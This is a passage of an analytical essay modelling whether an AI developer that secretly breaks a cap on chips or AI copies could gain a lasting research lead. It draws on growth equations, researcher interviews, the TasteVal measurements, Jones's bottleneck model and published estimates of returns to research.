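A simple model of research with constant computing power includes this effect:

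dA/dt = (A^g × K)^κ × (A^h × L)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here K and L are now the fixed numbers of chips for experiments and for copies. The exponent g measures how much a rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, stretches the chips used for experiments, and h measures how much it raises the output of the AI researchers. κ is the effect of experiments on progress, and λ and β have their earlier meanings. With K and L fixed, progress speeds itself up if

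κg + λh > β

If experiments play no part (κ = 0) and a gain in efficiency raises the researchers' output in proportion (h = 1), this reduces to λ > β, the familiar condition that r must exceed 1. The least certain quantity is h, since nobody has yet been able to measure how much AI researchers improve with better algorithms. Both g and h should fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do.

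In this model, a shortage of experimental compute may last only until the next improvement in software, but much depends on the kind of experiment. Whitfill and Wu note that more efficient algorithms do not change the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, because they increase the effective size of the frontier model and of the experiments equally. The shortage eases only if developers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, which take less compute to train as algorithms improve.

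### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee joined the company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times the mental work in total. In this scenario, the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies without giving up any experiments.

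Most of the five expected that the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for chips. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times.

They disagreed about how much more the copies could get out of each experiment by thinking better. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies might pick more of those. The copies could also prevent a broad class of mistakes, such as realising only after running an experiment that it addressed the wrong question.

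Extra copies would help most with small experiments, because writing the code takes longer than running it. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher noted that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models could have rejected one of the techniques behind modern chatbots. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little further training, uses few chips, so the copies could do much more of it.

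A speedup of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the work corresponds to an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44. If the same exponent held for smaller increases, four times the work would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.84 times. This probably understates the gain from the first few copies, since experiments become scarcer with each copy added. But part of the imagined speedup comes from faster thinking, which more copies would not provide. The estimates also come from only five people, whom the interviewers already knew, so the sample is small and may be unrepresentative. These people were guessing about a situation nobody had seen.

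### The SlowCorp thought experiment

A thought experiment published online in 2025 tries to make such guesses easier by first imagining a company with less labour. NormalCorp is an ordinary leading AI company with about 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has a fifth of the staff, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only about a week. It gets the same total computing power, to use within that week. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less. The thought experiment includes a guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the year or less.

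AutomatedCorp reverses the comparison. It has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, but no more computing power than NormalCorp. The argument is that if losing so much labour would slow research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up about as much. The author's best guess was a 20-fold speedup. Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why returns to labour should start to fall sharply at the amount of labour companies happen to have today.

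One answer is that companies choose that level by hiring people and buying chips until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same benefit, so a large shift toward either should hurt. The author replied that the balance has kept changing, since computing power has grown so much since AlexNet, and that companies cannot hire employees who think 50 times as fast at any price.

A more damaging objection is that SlowCorp has no established way to use its 625,000 H100 chips per researcher. It could not finish a normal large training run, because those take more than a week. If every company had always worked under these conditions, researchers would have developed training methods that use far more chips for a much shorter time, and would have automated much more of the routine testing. SlowCorp would then still be slower than today's companies, but nobody can say by how much. Comparing SlowCorp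 as described with today's companies therefore exaggerates how much losing labour slows research, and so may also exaggerate how much adding labour speeds it up.

Other critics thought that 10 times was more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might make the same twenty discoveries fifty times over. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also much faster and more capable. This doesn't apply to a defector, whose copies are the same model as its rival's and run at the same speed, so the defector lacks most of AutomatedCorp's advantages.

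### Measurements from 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives the first direct evidence of how far better thinking can replace experiments. It measured how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. On eight AI research tasks, each model decided what to test while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the experiments, using up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

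The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching comparable results with less than half the computing time. Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models. The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

Better judgement has the same effect as more experimental compute, and at this rate it could soon matter more than a fourfold difference in chips. But it comes from a better model, which a compliant rival can also run. To gain an advantage from numbers alone, the defector would have to use its extra copies to think harder about each experiment. The same-chips defector in the original example has a quarter of its rival's experimental compute, so it would need to learn four times as much from each hour of that compute just to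 keep up on experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test, in which Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set conditions for stopping a failing run. It became 1.38 times as efficient for 53 percent more total cost, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The defector in the worked example would have sixteen times as many copies per experimental chip as its rival, which would allow far more extra thinking than this test covered.

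Copies that can predict an experiment's result do not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of that gap by October 2030. Extra copies would then be considerably more useful to a developer short of computing power for experiments, at least for experiments of this kind.

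The tasks are easier than real AI research in ways that favour thinking over testing. They need only one chip, and a program scores each attempt quickly and accurately. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and the best mostly combined or adapted known methods.

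Extra computing power may not help weaker agents much. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex agent by having it research eight topics and write papers about the results. Replacing its A6000 chips with much faster H100s did not consistently improve the papers, and the average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experimental design held the agent back, so a same-chips defector running agents like these could have given up some of its experiments without losing much. But extra copies would not have helped it much either, because they would have designed experiments just as badly.

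## Data and physical experiments as limits

More chips let a developer run more experiments on computers, but they can't supply facts that nobody has observed or make cells grow faster. These limits affect AI research less than most other fields. But a defector that wants power over its rivals needs particular technologies, and many depend on data from the physical world and on slow work in laboratories and factories.

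### Data that copies can make themselves

Developers have trained language models mostly on human-written text, and the supply of new text is running short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Experts can write out solutions for models to imitate, but this may stop helping once the models are better than the experts.

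A shortage of human text affects the defector and its rivals equally, since they can all read the same internet. The defector gains only where its extra copies can produce the missing data. They can do this in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. A model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that pass the check. Chan and colleagues think AI research is also suited to this, because agents can quickly test a change and measure whether it helped.

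Extra copies matter most for problems that the model rarely solves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table assumes, for illustration, that every copy in the worked example makes one attempt at the same problem.

| Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Compliant rival (20,000 attempts) | Defector (80,000 attempts) |
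|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 55% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The defector gains nothing on easy problems, but on the hardest it is up to four times as likely to find a solution that it can learn from. The rival can make the same 80,000 attempts by working four times as long. The formula also overstates the defector's advantage because it treats attempts as independent, when copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways.

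### Fields where no program can mark the answers

In much of biology, only an experiment can show whether an idea is right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a genetic lead for reversing cell ageing. The agent cannot tell whether the idea works until somebody tests it. Four times as many copies could produce four times as many proposals, but the laboratory testing them would test no more than before.

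Markets and wars are also difficult because opponents react. A trading strategy that would have made money last year may fail once other traders notice it. Armed forces have records of only a few recent wars, and the next enemy will have studied them too. Copies can fight millions of simulated battles against each other, but they will learn any errors in the simulator.

Past data collection therefore matters a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs cluster in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science. Extra AI copies can't easily reproduce valuable measurements that a rival keeps secret.

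### Jones's model of bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones offers a way to calculate how much such limits matter. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the others, where "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of AI on a field then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the whole. In symbols, progress is proportional to

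[average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so excellence at one task can make up for weakness at another. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, in which the lowest values count most. θ plays the same role as ρ in the formula for copies and experimental compute, where a value of −1 meant that even unlimited copies could only double research.

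Jones asks how much faster research would go if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of that pays for machine tasks and θ is −1, progress would be

(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

times as fast. Half of the effect comes from machine tasks no longer holding up the rest, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. The institution can then spend its old machine budget on people, which gives another factor of 1.5. In practice, AI performs only some machine tasks, and taking over human tasks would change the result much more.

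| What AI becomes infinitely good at (θ = −1) | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 1.44 |
| All current machine tasks | 2.25 |
| All current machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| All current machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225 |

A laboratory science makes the problem easy to see. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the work is thinking and 40 percent is physical, and that AI becomes a thousand times as productive at all the thinking. If the laboratory stays the same and θ is −1, research speeds up by

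1 / (0.6/1000 + 0.4) ≈ 2.5

An ordinary average would have given about 600. Jones points out that Amdahl's law is the harmonic case, and here physical work corresponds to the steps that must run in sequence. Making the AI a million times as productive would add almost nothing. If the laboratory could move the money it saved on thinking into physical work, it would reach about 5.7 times its old speed, still far short of a thousandfold improvement.

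The result depends heavily on θ. Jones relies on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found θ below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they examined and about −1 in the median field. That study compared teams of people, so it may not apply to machines. Jones also argues that a computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. At −0.2, the low end of Davidson's range for AI research, infinitely good machines would speed up progress by a factor of about 11 rather than 2.25. But researchers can probably work around a shortage of chips more easily than a shortage of laboratories.

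Jones applies the model to what Dario Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at once. If θ is −1 and computers can't do at least half of the research tasks that people now do, no number of copies would make research ten times as fast. Breaking a cap doesn't remove this limit, because the defector's copies can do only the same kinds of task as its rival's.

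### Estimates for different fields

Jones is also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions and estimated how far AI could raise scientific output on a fixed budget. The table gives the estimates for three scenarios, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) and the Chinese outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
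|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | about 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

Physical work takes up about 40 percent of researchers' hours in chemistry, biology and materials science, but only about 4 percent in most fields. The figure of 16 comes from Anthropic's assumption that AI could replace an hour of a researcher's time, worth $95, for about $6. If AI's costs halved, the gain in a fully digital field would double. For a field with 40 percent physical work, Jones's formula with θ at −1 gives a gain of 3.3 times, in line with the table. Halving AI's costs would raise that gain only to 3.9, and further cuts would soon add little.

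All these figures come from a model, and nobody has observed them. Radar Digital notes that they leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, language models also produced most of the key measures. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the software assigned about three in ten to the wrong research task. Jones helped write both works, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the model.

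A more important problem for judging speed is that the estimates count working hours but not waiting time. A biologist may spend only a few hours on cells that take weeks to grow, and doctors in a clinical trial may have to follow patients for years. Laboratory fields could therefore speed up by less than the table suggests. AI research involves waiting too. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving an existing model with further training, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs.

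### What scientists report

Early evidence suggests that scientists are already producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. They put most of that time back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). They also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks that AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

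Jones's model predicts this, but a backlog of untested ideas can grow for other reasons. If AI makes ideas easy to generate, scientists may collect many that are not worth testing. A laboratory with a longer backlog may also be making discoveries faster than before, because it can test the best ideas first.

A survey like this can show where scientists feel held up, but not how many more discoveries they made with AI, since it had no matched group working without it. Hours saved can also mislead, because speed and value can differ. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in minutes instead of days, but might never have built it without AI. For this reason, METR (2026) mainly asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed how much more value they created with AI. Expectations are even weaker evidence. In *Science at the Frontier* by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), 98 percent of the scientists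 surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

All three surveys were about working with AI as it is today, and none included a question about how much a research group would gain from four times as many AI copies if its laboratory stayed the same.

### Getting more out of the physical world

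AI copies that choose experiments well need fewer of them. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London took most of a decade to work out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's AI agent Co-Scientist proposed the same unpublished explanation within two days and ranked it first out of five. Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years.

In another case described by Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a very small sample, and the developer naturally publicises its successes. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that AI can compare past results with proposed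 hypotheses on a scale that no individual could, and so improve the design of the next experiment even when laboratory work limits the speed of research.

Copies also have to recognise bad ideas, and they may be poor at this. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists judged hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and found that AI seldom rejects an idea. Extra copies of the same model would help little, since they share its errors of judgement.

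Simulation can replace some physical tests if the simulator is accurate. More often, it narrows down what to test. Jones (2026), in the talk *AI in Research & Development*, described how Google DeepMind's GNoME system was trained on known stable materials and predicted about ten times as many new ones. Chemists still have to make a material and measure its properties before anyone can use it. Jones makes a similar point about AlphaFold, which made predicting the shapes of proteins much faster, but designing a drug involves many other steps. Simulations also need chips, so the same-chips defector could run fewer of them than its rival.

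Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, address the problem more directly. In Jones's terms, they raise the share of tasks that machines perform, which matters far more than making machines better at the tasks they already do. Google DeepMind and Ginkgo Bioworks are investing in such laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. But Google DeepMind wrote in July 2026 that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage.

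In the *ENPIRE* robotics experiments, each extra agent came with its own robot, so a defector that added copies without adding robots would not get the same speedup. A robot can also try a new movement immediately, whereas a cell biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

A large laboratory can avoid some of the waiting by running many trials at once. Suppose that one of a million candidates works, each round of experiments takes four weeks, and a round of n tests narrows the possibilities by a factor of n.

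| Tests in each round | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 24 weeks |
| 100 | 3 | 12 weeks |
| 400 | 3 | 12 weeks |
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 weeks |

Going from 10 tests per round to 100 halves the time, but going from 100 to 400 saves nothing, because the laboratory still needs a third round. Even testing all million candidates together would take four weeks. Clinical trials have the same problem. Doctors can enrol more patients to detect a small effect, but they still have to wait five years to learn whether a drug is safe after five years.

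### Where extra copies help most

The next table applies the harmonic formula to a defector with four times as many copies as its rival and the same laboratories. The 4 and 40 percent shares are the estimates of researchers' hours above, and the other shares are assumptions. The last column uses the illustrative λ of 0.5 from the worked example.

| Type of research | Physical share of the work | Research effort with 4 times the copies | Research effort with unlimited copies | Speed with 4 times the copies |
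|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and much software | 0% | 4.0 | no ceiling | 2.0 |
| Most fields outside the laboratory | 4% | 3.6 | 25 | 1.9 |
| Biology, chemistry, materials science | 40% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Clinical trials, building and testing large machines | 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

AI research belongs near the top of the table because it needs little physical work, although it does need chips for experiments. A defector could therefore pull ahead in AI and still be slow to turn its lead into new medicines, materials or weapons. Chan and colleagues point out that even a defector with superhuman AI would need time to run scientific experiments and set up supply chains for specialised materials. Jones adds that slow tasks hold back each technology, and slow technologies then hold back the whole economy.

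Cyber operations are among the best uses for extra copies, because an agent can try an attack on a test machine and find out at once whether it worked. Radar Digital reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had generated 948 exploits that gave full control of a Linux system, in a test costing $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. More copies could have produced them faster. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, and Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields. They expect biology to be less balanced. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

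Extra copies help least where rivals own most of the laboratories and factories. Suppose that a rival has a quarter of the defector's copies but four times its laboratories. If 40 percent of the work is physical, the defector's research effort is 1.8 and the rival's is

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) ≈ 1.4

so the defector is still ahead. If 80 percent is physical, the defector's effort is 1.2 and the rival's is 2.5. Under these assumptions, the two are level when physical work makes up exactly half of the total.

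The defector could try to rent laboratories or build its own. Rivals that knew about the violation could refuse to sell it equipment or run its experiments, and large orders could expose a secret project. The more-chips defector would have much the same difficulty, because its 300,000 extra chips would replace laboratory work only where a simulation was good enough.

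## Whether a research lead grows or fades

With λ at 0.5, the more-chips defector does research twice as fast as its rival. The same-chips defector is 1.17 times as fast as its rival under the stricter cap, which holds copies to a tenth of the chips. These are speeds at a single moment. Better algorithms make AI researchers more capable or let them run on less compute, so each side's discoveries this year affect how much research it can do next year.

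### Returns to research

The growth model introduced earlier, with R standing for research effort of every kind, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them or buy more chips. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Setting R equal to A, and leaving out constants, gives

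dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, express the same condition as one number. When research effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort raises efficiency enough to more than double the AI workforce, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, the workforce less than doubles, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

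### The same path at a different speed

Suppose that at every level of A, the defector puts in m times the effort that its rival puts in at that level. The defector's equation is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (m × R)^λ = m^λ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

This is the rival's equation multiplied by m^λ. The defector therefore follows the same path as its rival, but m^λ times faster:

A_defector(t) = A_rival(m^λ × t)

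After t months, a defector's lead is (m^λ − 1) × t months, whatever r is. The same-chips defector is about two months ahead after one year and four months ahead after two. The more-chips defector is a year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two.

An intelligence explosion makes each month of lead a bigger advantage, but it does not lengthen these leads. The next table shows the ratio of the defector's algorithmic efficiency to its rival's. It assumes, for illustration, that λ is 0.5 and that the rival's efficiency initially triples each year, roughly the recent rate.

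| r | Same-chips defector after two years (4 months ahead) | More-chips defector after one year (1 year ahead) | More-chips defector after two years (2 years ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.6 | about 180 |

In the model, with r at 1.5, the efficiency of the defector with more chips reaches infinity after 2.7 years and the rival's after 5.5. Real software has limits, so r must eventually drop below 1, as Chan and colleagues note, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists several things that could stop an explosion well short of the limits of intelligence. For example, even the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of a given set of chips, and some skills may lack training data.

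If both sides face the same limit on how far AI can improve, the defector reaches it first and its rival reaches it later. A one-year lead could then be enormously valuable for a while and nearly worthless afterwards. Some parts of AI software may reach their limits soon. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level programs that run on AI chips already use 50 percent of the chips' capacity, nobody can improve them more than twofold.

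### When research effort grows from outside

The formula for the lead assumes that research effort grows only because algorithms improve. In the past, it grew mostly because companies hired people and bought chips. If each side's effort grows at a rate g for such reasons, and the defector always has m times as much as its rival, the lead eventually levels off at

ln(m) / g

A defector with m times its rival's effort can never be further ahead than the time the rival needs to multiply its own effort by m. If effort triples every year, the more-chips defector's lead never exceeds about 15 months. A defector with 1.37 times the effort, like the same-chips defector under the stricter cap, never gets more than about three and a half months ahead. These limits do not depend on λ or β.

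The source of growth also matters if inspectors catch the more-chips defector after a year and limit it to the same resources as its rival. If past research speeds up further research, the defector stays a year ahead of its rival on the same path. If research effort grows because of outside factors, the defector's lead is about eight months when the inspectors catch it, three months two years later and one month two years after that. The lead shrinks because the extra research from that first year becomes an ever smaller share of all the research done.

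AI research is now somewhere between these cases. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that in 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent months earlier that year. The more of the work AI does, the less a lead should fade by itself.

### When the cap fixes the number of copies

An agreement might allow 20,000 copies however efficient the software becomes. As each copy needs fewer chips, a defector can run more copies, but a compliant rival cannot. If each copy does the same amount of work as before, the rival's effort R stays constant and the growth equation has the solution

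A^β = A₀^β + β × R^λ × t

where A₀ is the starting level. In the long run, A grows only as t^(1/β). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains why such growth slows. In this kind of model, steady exponential progress needs a growing population of researchers, and gains in efficiency are what make a population of AI researchers grow.

The defector starts with four times its rival's copies, and the ratio then rises. The next table compares the more-chips defector's lead under the two kinds of cap, using the same illustrative starting rate and λ as before and leaving out experiments.

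| r | Lead after one year, cap on chips | Lead after one year, fixed number of copies | Lead after two years, cap on chips | Lead after two years, fixed number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 2.6 years | 2 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 3.1 years | 2 years | 33 years |

Under a fixed number of copies, the gap grows without limit at every value of r, and it does so within a finite time if r is above 1. With r at 1.5, for example, the defector's efficiency becomes infinite after 2.7 years, when its rival's has risen only eightfold. The leads in the last column are long mainly because the rival has almost stopped accelerating, so they assume the rival keeps complying for decades after it has fallen behind.

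A fixed number also makes secret cheating on the same chips more attractive. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient and the rival moves all the chips its copies no longer need to experiments. If σ is 1, the same-chips defector's speed advantage grows from 1.17 times to about 1.8 times. If copies and experiments are poor substitutes, with ρ at −0.5, its advantage starts at 1.35 times and levels off at about 2.4 times.

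### Caps that rise with efficiency

A cap on the chips used for copies avoids this problem, because the compliant rival's copies multiply along with the defector's. But it also leaves the feedback running for everyone, so if r is above 1, all the parties to the agreement accelerate together. A fixed limit on the number of copies stops this part of the feedback among those who comply, which may be the purpose of the agreement, but it increases the reward for cheating as software improves.

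Negotiators could choose something in between by letting the permitted number of copies grow as A^q, where q is between 0 (a fixed number) and 1 (a cap on chips). Putting this into the growth equation shows that compliant developers accelerate only if

q > 1/r

With r at 1.5, the dividing line is q = 2/3. At that value, once software became eight times as efficient, the agreement would allow four times the original number of copies, and progress would continue at a constant percentage rate. A defector with the same number of chips could run eight times the original number. Its advantage would still grow, but more slowly than under a fixed cap. Setting q correctly would require a good estimate of r, which nobody has.

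Another option is to limit efficiency improvements directly. *Efficiency vs Capability* calculates that, under its central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion. The uncertainty around that estimate is many times larger than 6 percent, so regulators could not rely on a reduction that small.

### Better copies instead of more copies

Developers can also use better algorithms to make each copy more capable, which a cap on numbers does not prevent. Suppose, as in the earlier model that included experiments, that each copy's output grows as A^h. A compliant rival with a fixed number of copies then accelerates if

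h × λ > β

At h = 1, the rival would gain as much from better copies as it would otherwise have gained from more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues give figures that can be used to estimate h. They treat the work of AI researchers as the computing power that runs them, multiplied by their capability raised to the power γ. On their scale, γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, and capability rises as about the 6.5th power of algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying γ by 6.5 puts h between 1 and 2. They warn that the figures for γ are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models, so the estimate is very rough. Chan and colleagues add that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case quality would matter more than this calculation suggests.

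The defector would also get the better copies, so its advantage would still grow as its copies multiplied. But the rival would no longer be limited to slow t^(1/β) growth. The fixed cap harms a compliant rival most if the agreement also stops the training of new models, because the rival then has no easy way to improve its copies.

An agreement could limit capability instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would cross each limit only after getting better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve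 problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still use reinforcement learning to train models that are much better at research.

### The length of each cycle

In the growth equation, each discovery speeds up research at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before they can use it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It might be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new method of pretraining, and decades for a new way of making chips.

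Ord proves that efficiency can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time, the length of each improvement cycle, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first cycle takes two years and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into four years. But if every cycle takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so finite improvements per cycle can't make efficiency infinite in that time, though growth may still be faster than exponential.

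Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. As AI took over research, generation times would shorten and growth would accelerate. Once generation times stopped shortening, growth would continue at a constant but very high percentage rate, until it slowed near some limit.

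A minimum cycle length would reduce the defector's lead. Suppose each cycle takes four months for both sides, and the defector with more chips improves its algorithms by 80 percent per cycle while its rival improves by 40 percent. After a year, the defector's algorithms are 5.8 times as efficient as when it started, and the rival needs another nine months to reach the same level. Under the continuous formula, the defector would have been a year ahead. Extra copies are more valuable if they can shorten the cycle, but a training run may take three months or more however many copies are waiting for it.

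### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r with AI doing all the research. Existing estimates compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure effort in three fields of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability* compares such estimates, including Davidson and Houlden's for computer vision and Erdil and colleagues' for computer chess. It also adds its own estimate, based mainly on the falling cost of running models.

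| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Efficiency of AI models | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

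Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models, for instance, use methods from computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves out the research that produced those methods. If research in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than research in the field itself, the true r is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, staff grew by about 0.85 a year and computing power by 1.3. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of spending, effort grew by 1.15 a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, and dividing that by the growth in effort gives an r just below 1.

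The estimates of r were then adjusted for the need to run experiments. If σ is 1 and experiments have two-thirds of the weight, only the remaining third of research effort grows when AI copies multiply on a fixed stock of chips. This divides every estimate by three, so even the figure for language models falls to about 0.6. The adjustment assumes that better software does not let the same chips run more useful experiments. If it does, the reduction is smaller.

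### How fast an explosion would be

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's unadjusted values and nothing else held research back. Averaged over the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

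This result depends on λ as well as r. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work done, which most versions of the model rule out. That λ would also make the more-chips defector seven times as fast as its rival instead of twice as fast. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 44 months. An r above 1 therefore means that progress would accelerate, but not necessarily quickly.

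Errors in the data could make estimates of r too high or too low. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so past estimates may credit software with gains that also needed more chips. Chan and colleagues say this would make r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but thinks the effect is small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. But most estimates also leave out improvements in later training and in the tools that models use, which would make r too low.

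Unlike the standard model, *Efficiency vs Capability* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, since otherwise the tasks that only people can do would slow research down. The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and each must exceed 1. Both did in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew on the range of published evidence. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and its model leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

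Tasks that only people can do also limit the value of extra copies. The paper's central estimate of how easily one task substitutes for another implies that if AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited copies would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human staff would produce alone, and if AI can do 90 percent, to at most about 370 times. A defector would therefore gain much more from breaking the cap when research is almost fully automated than it would today.

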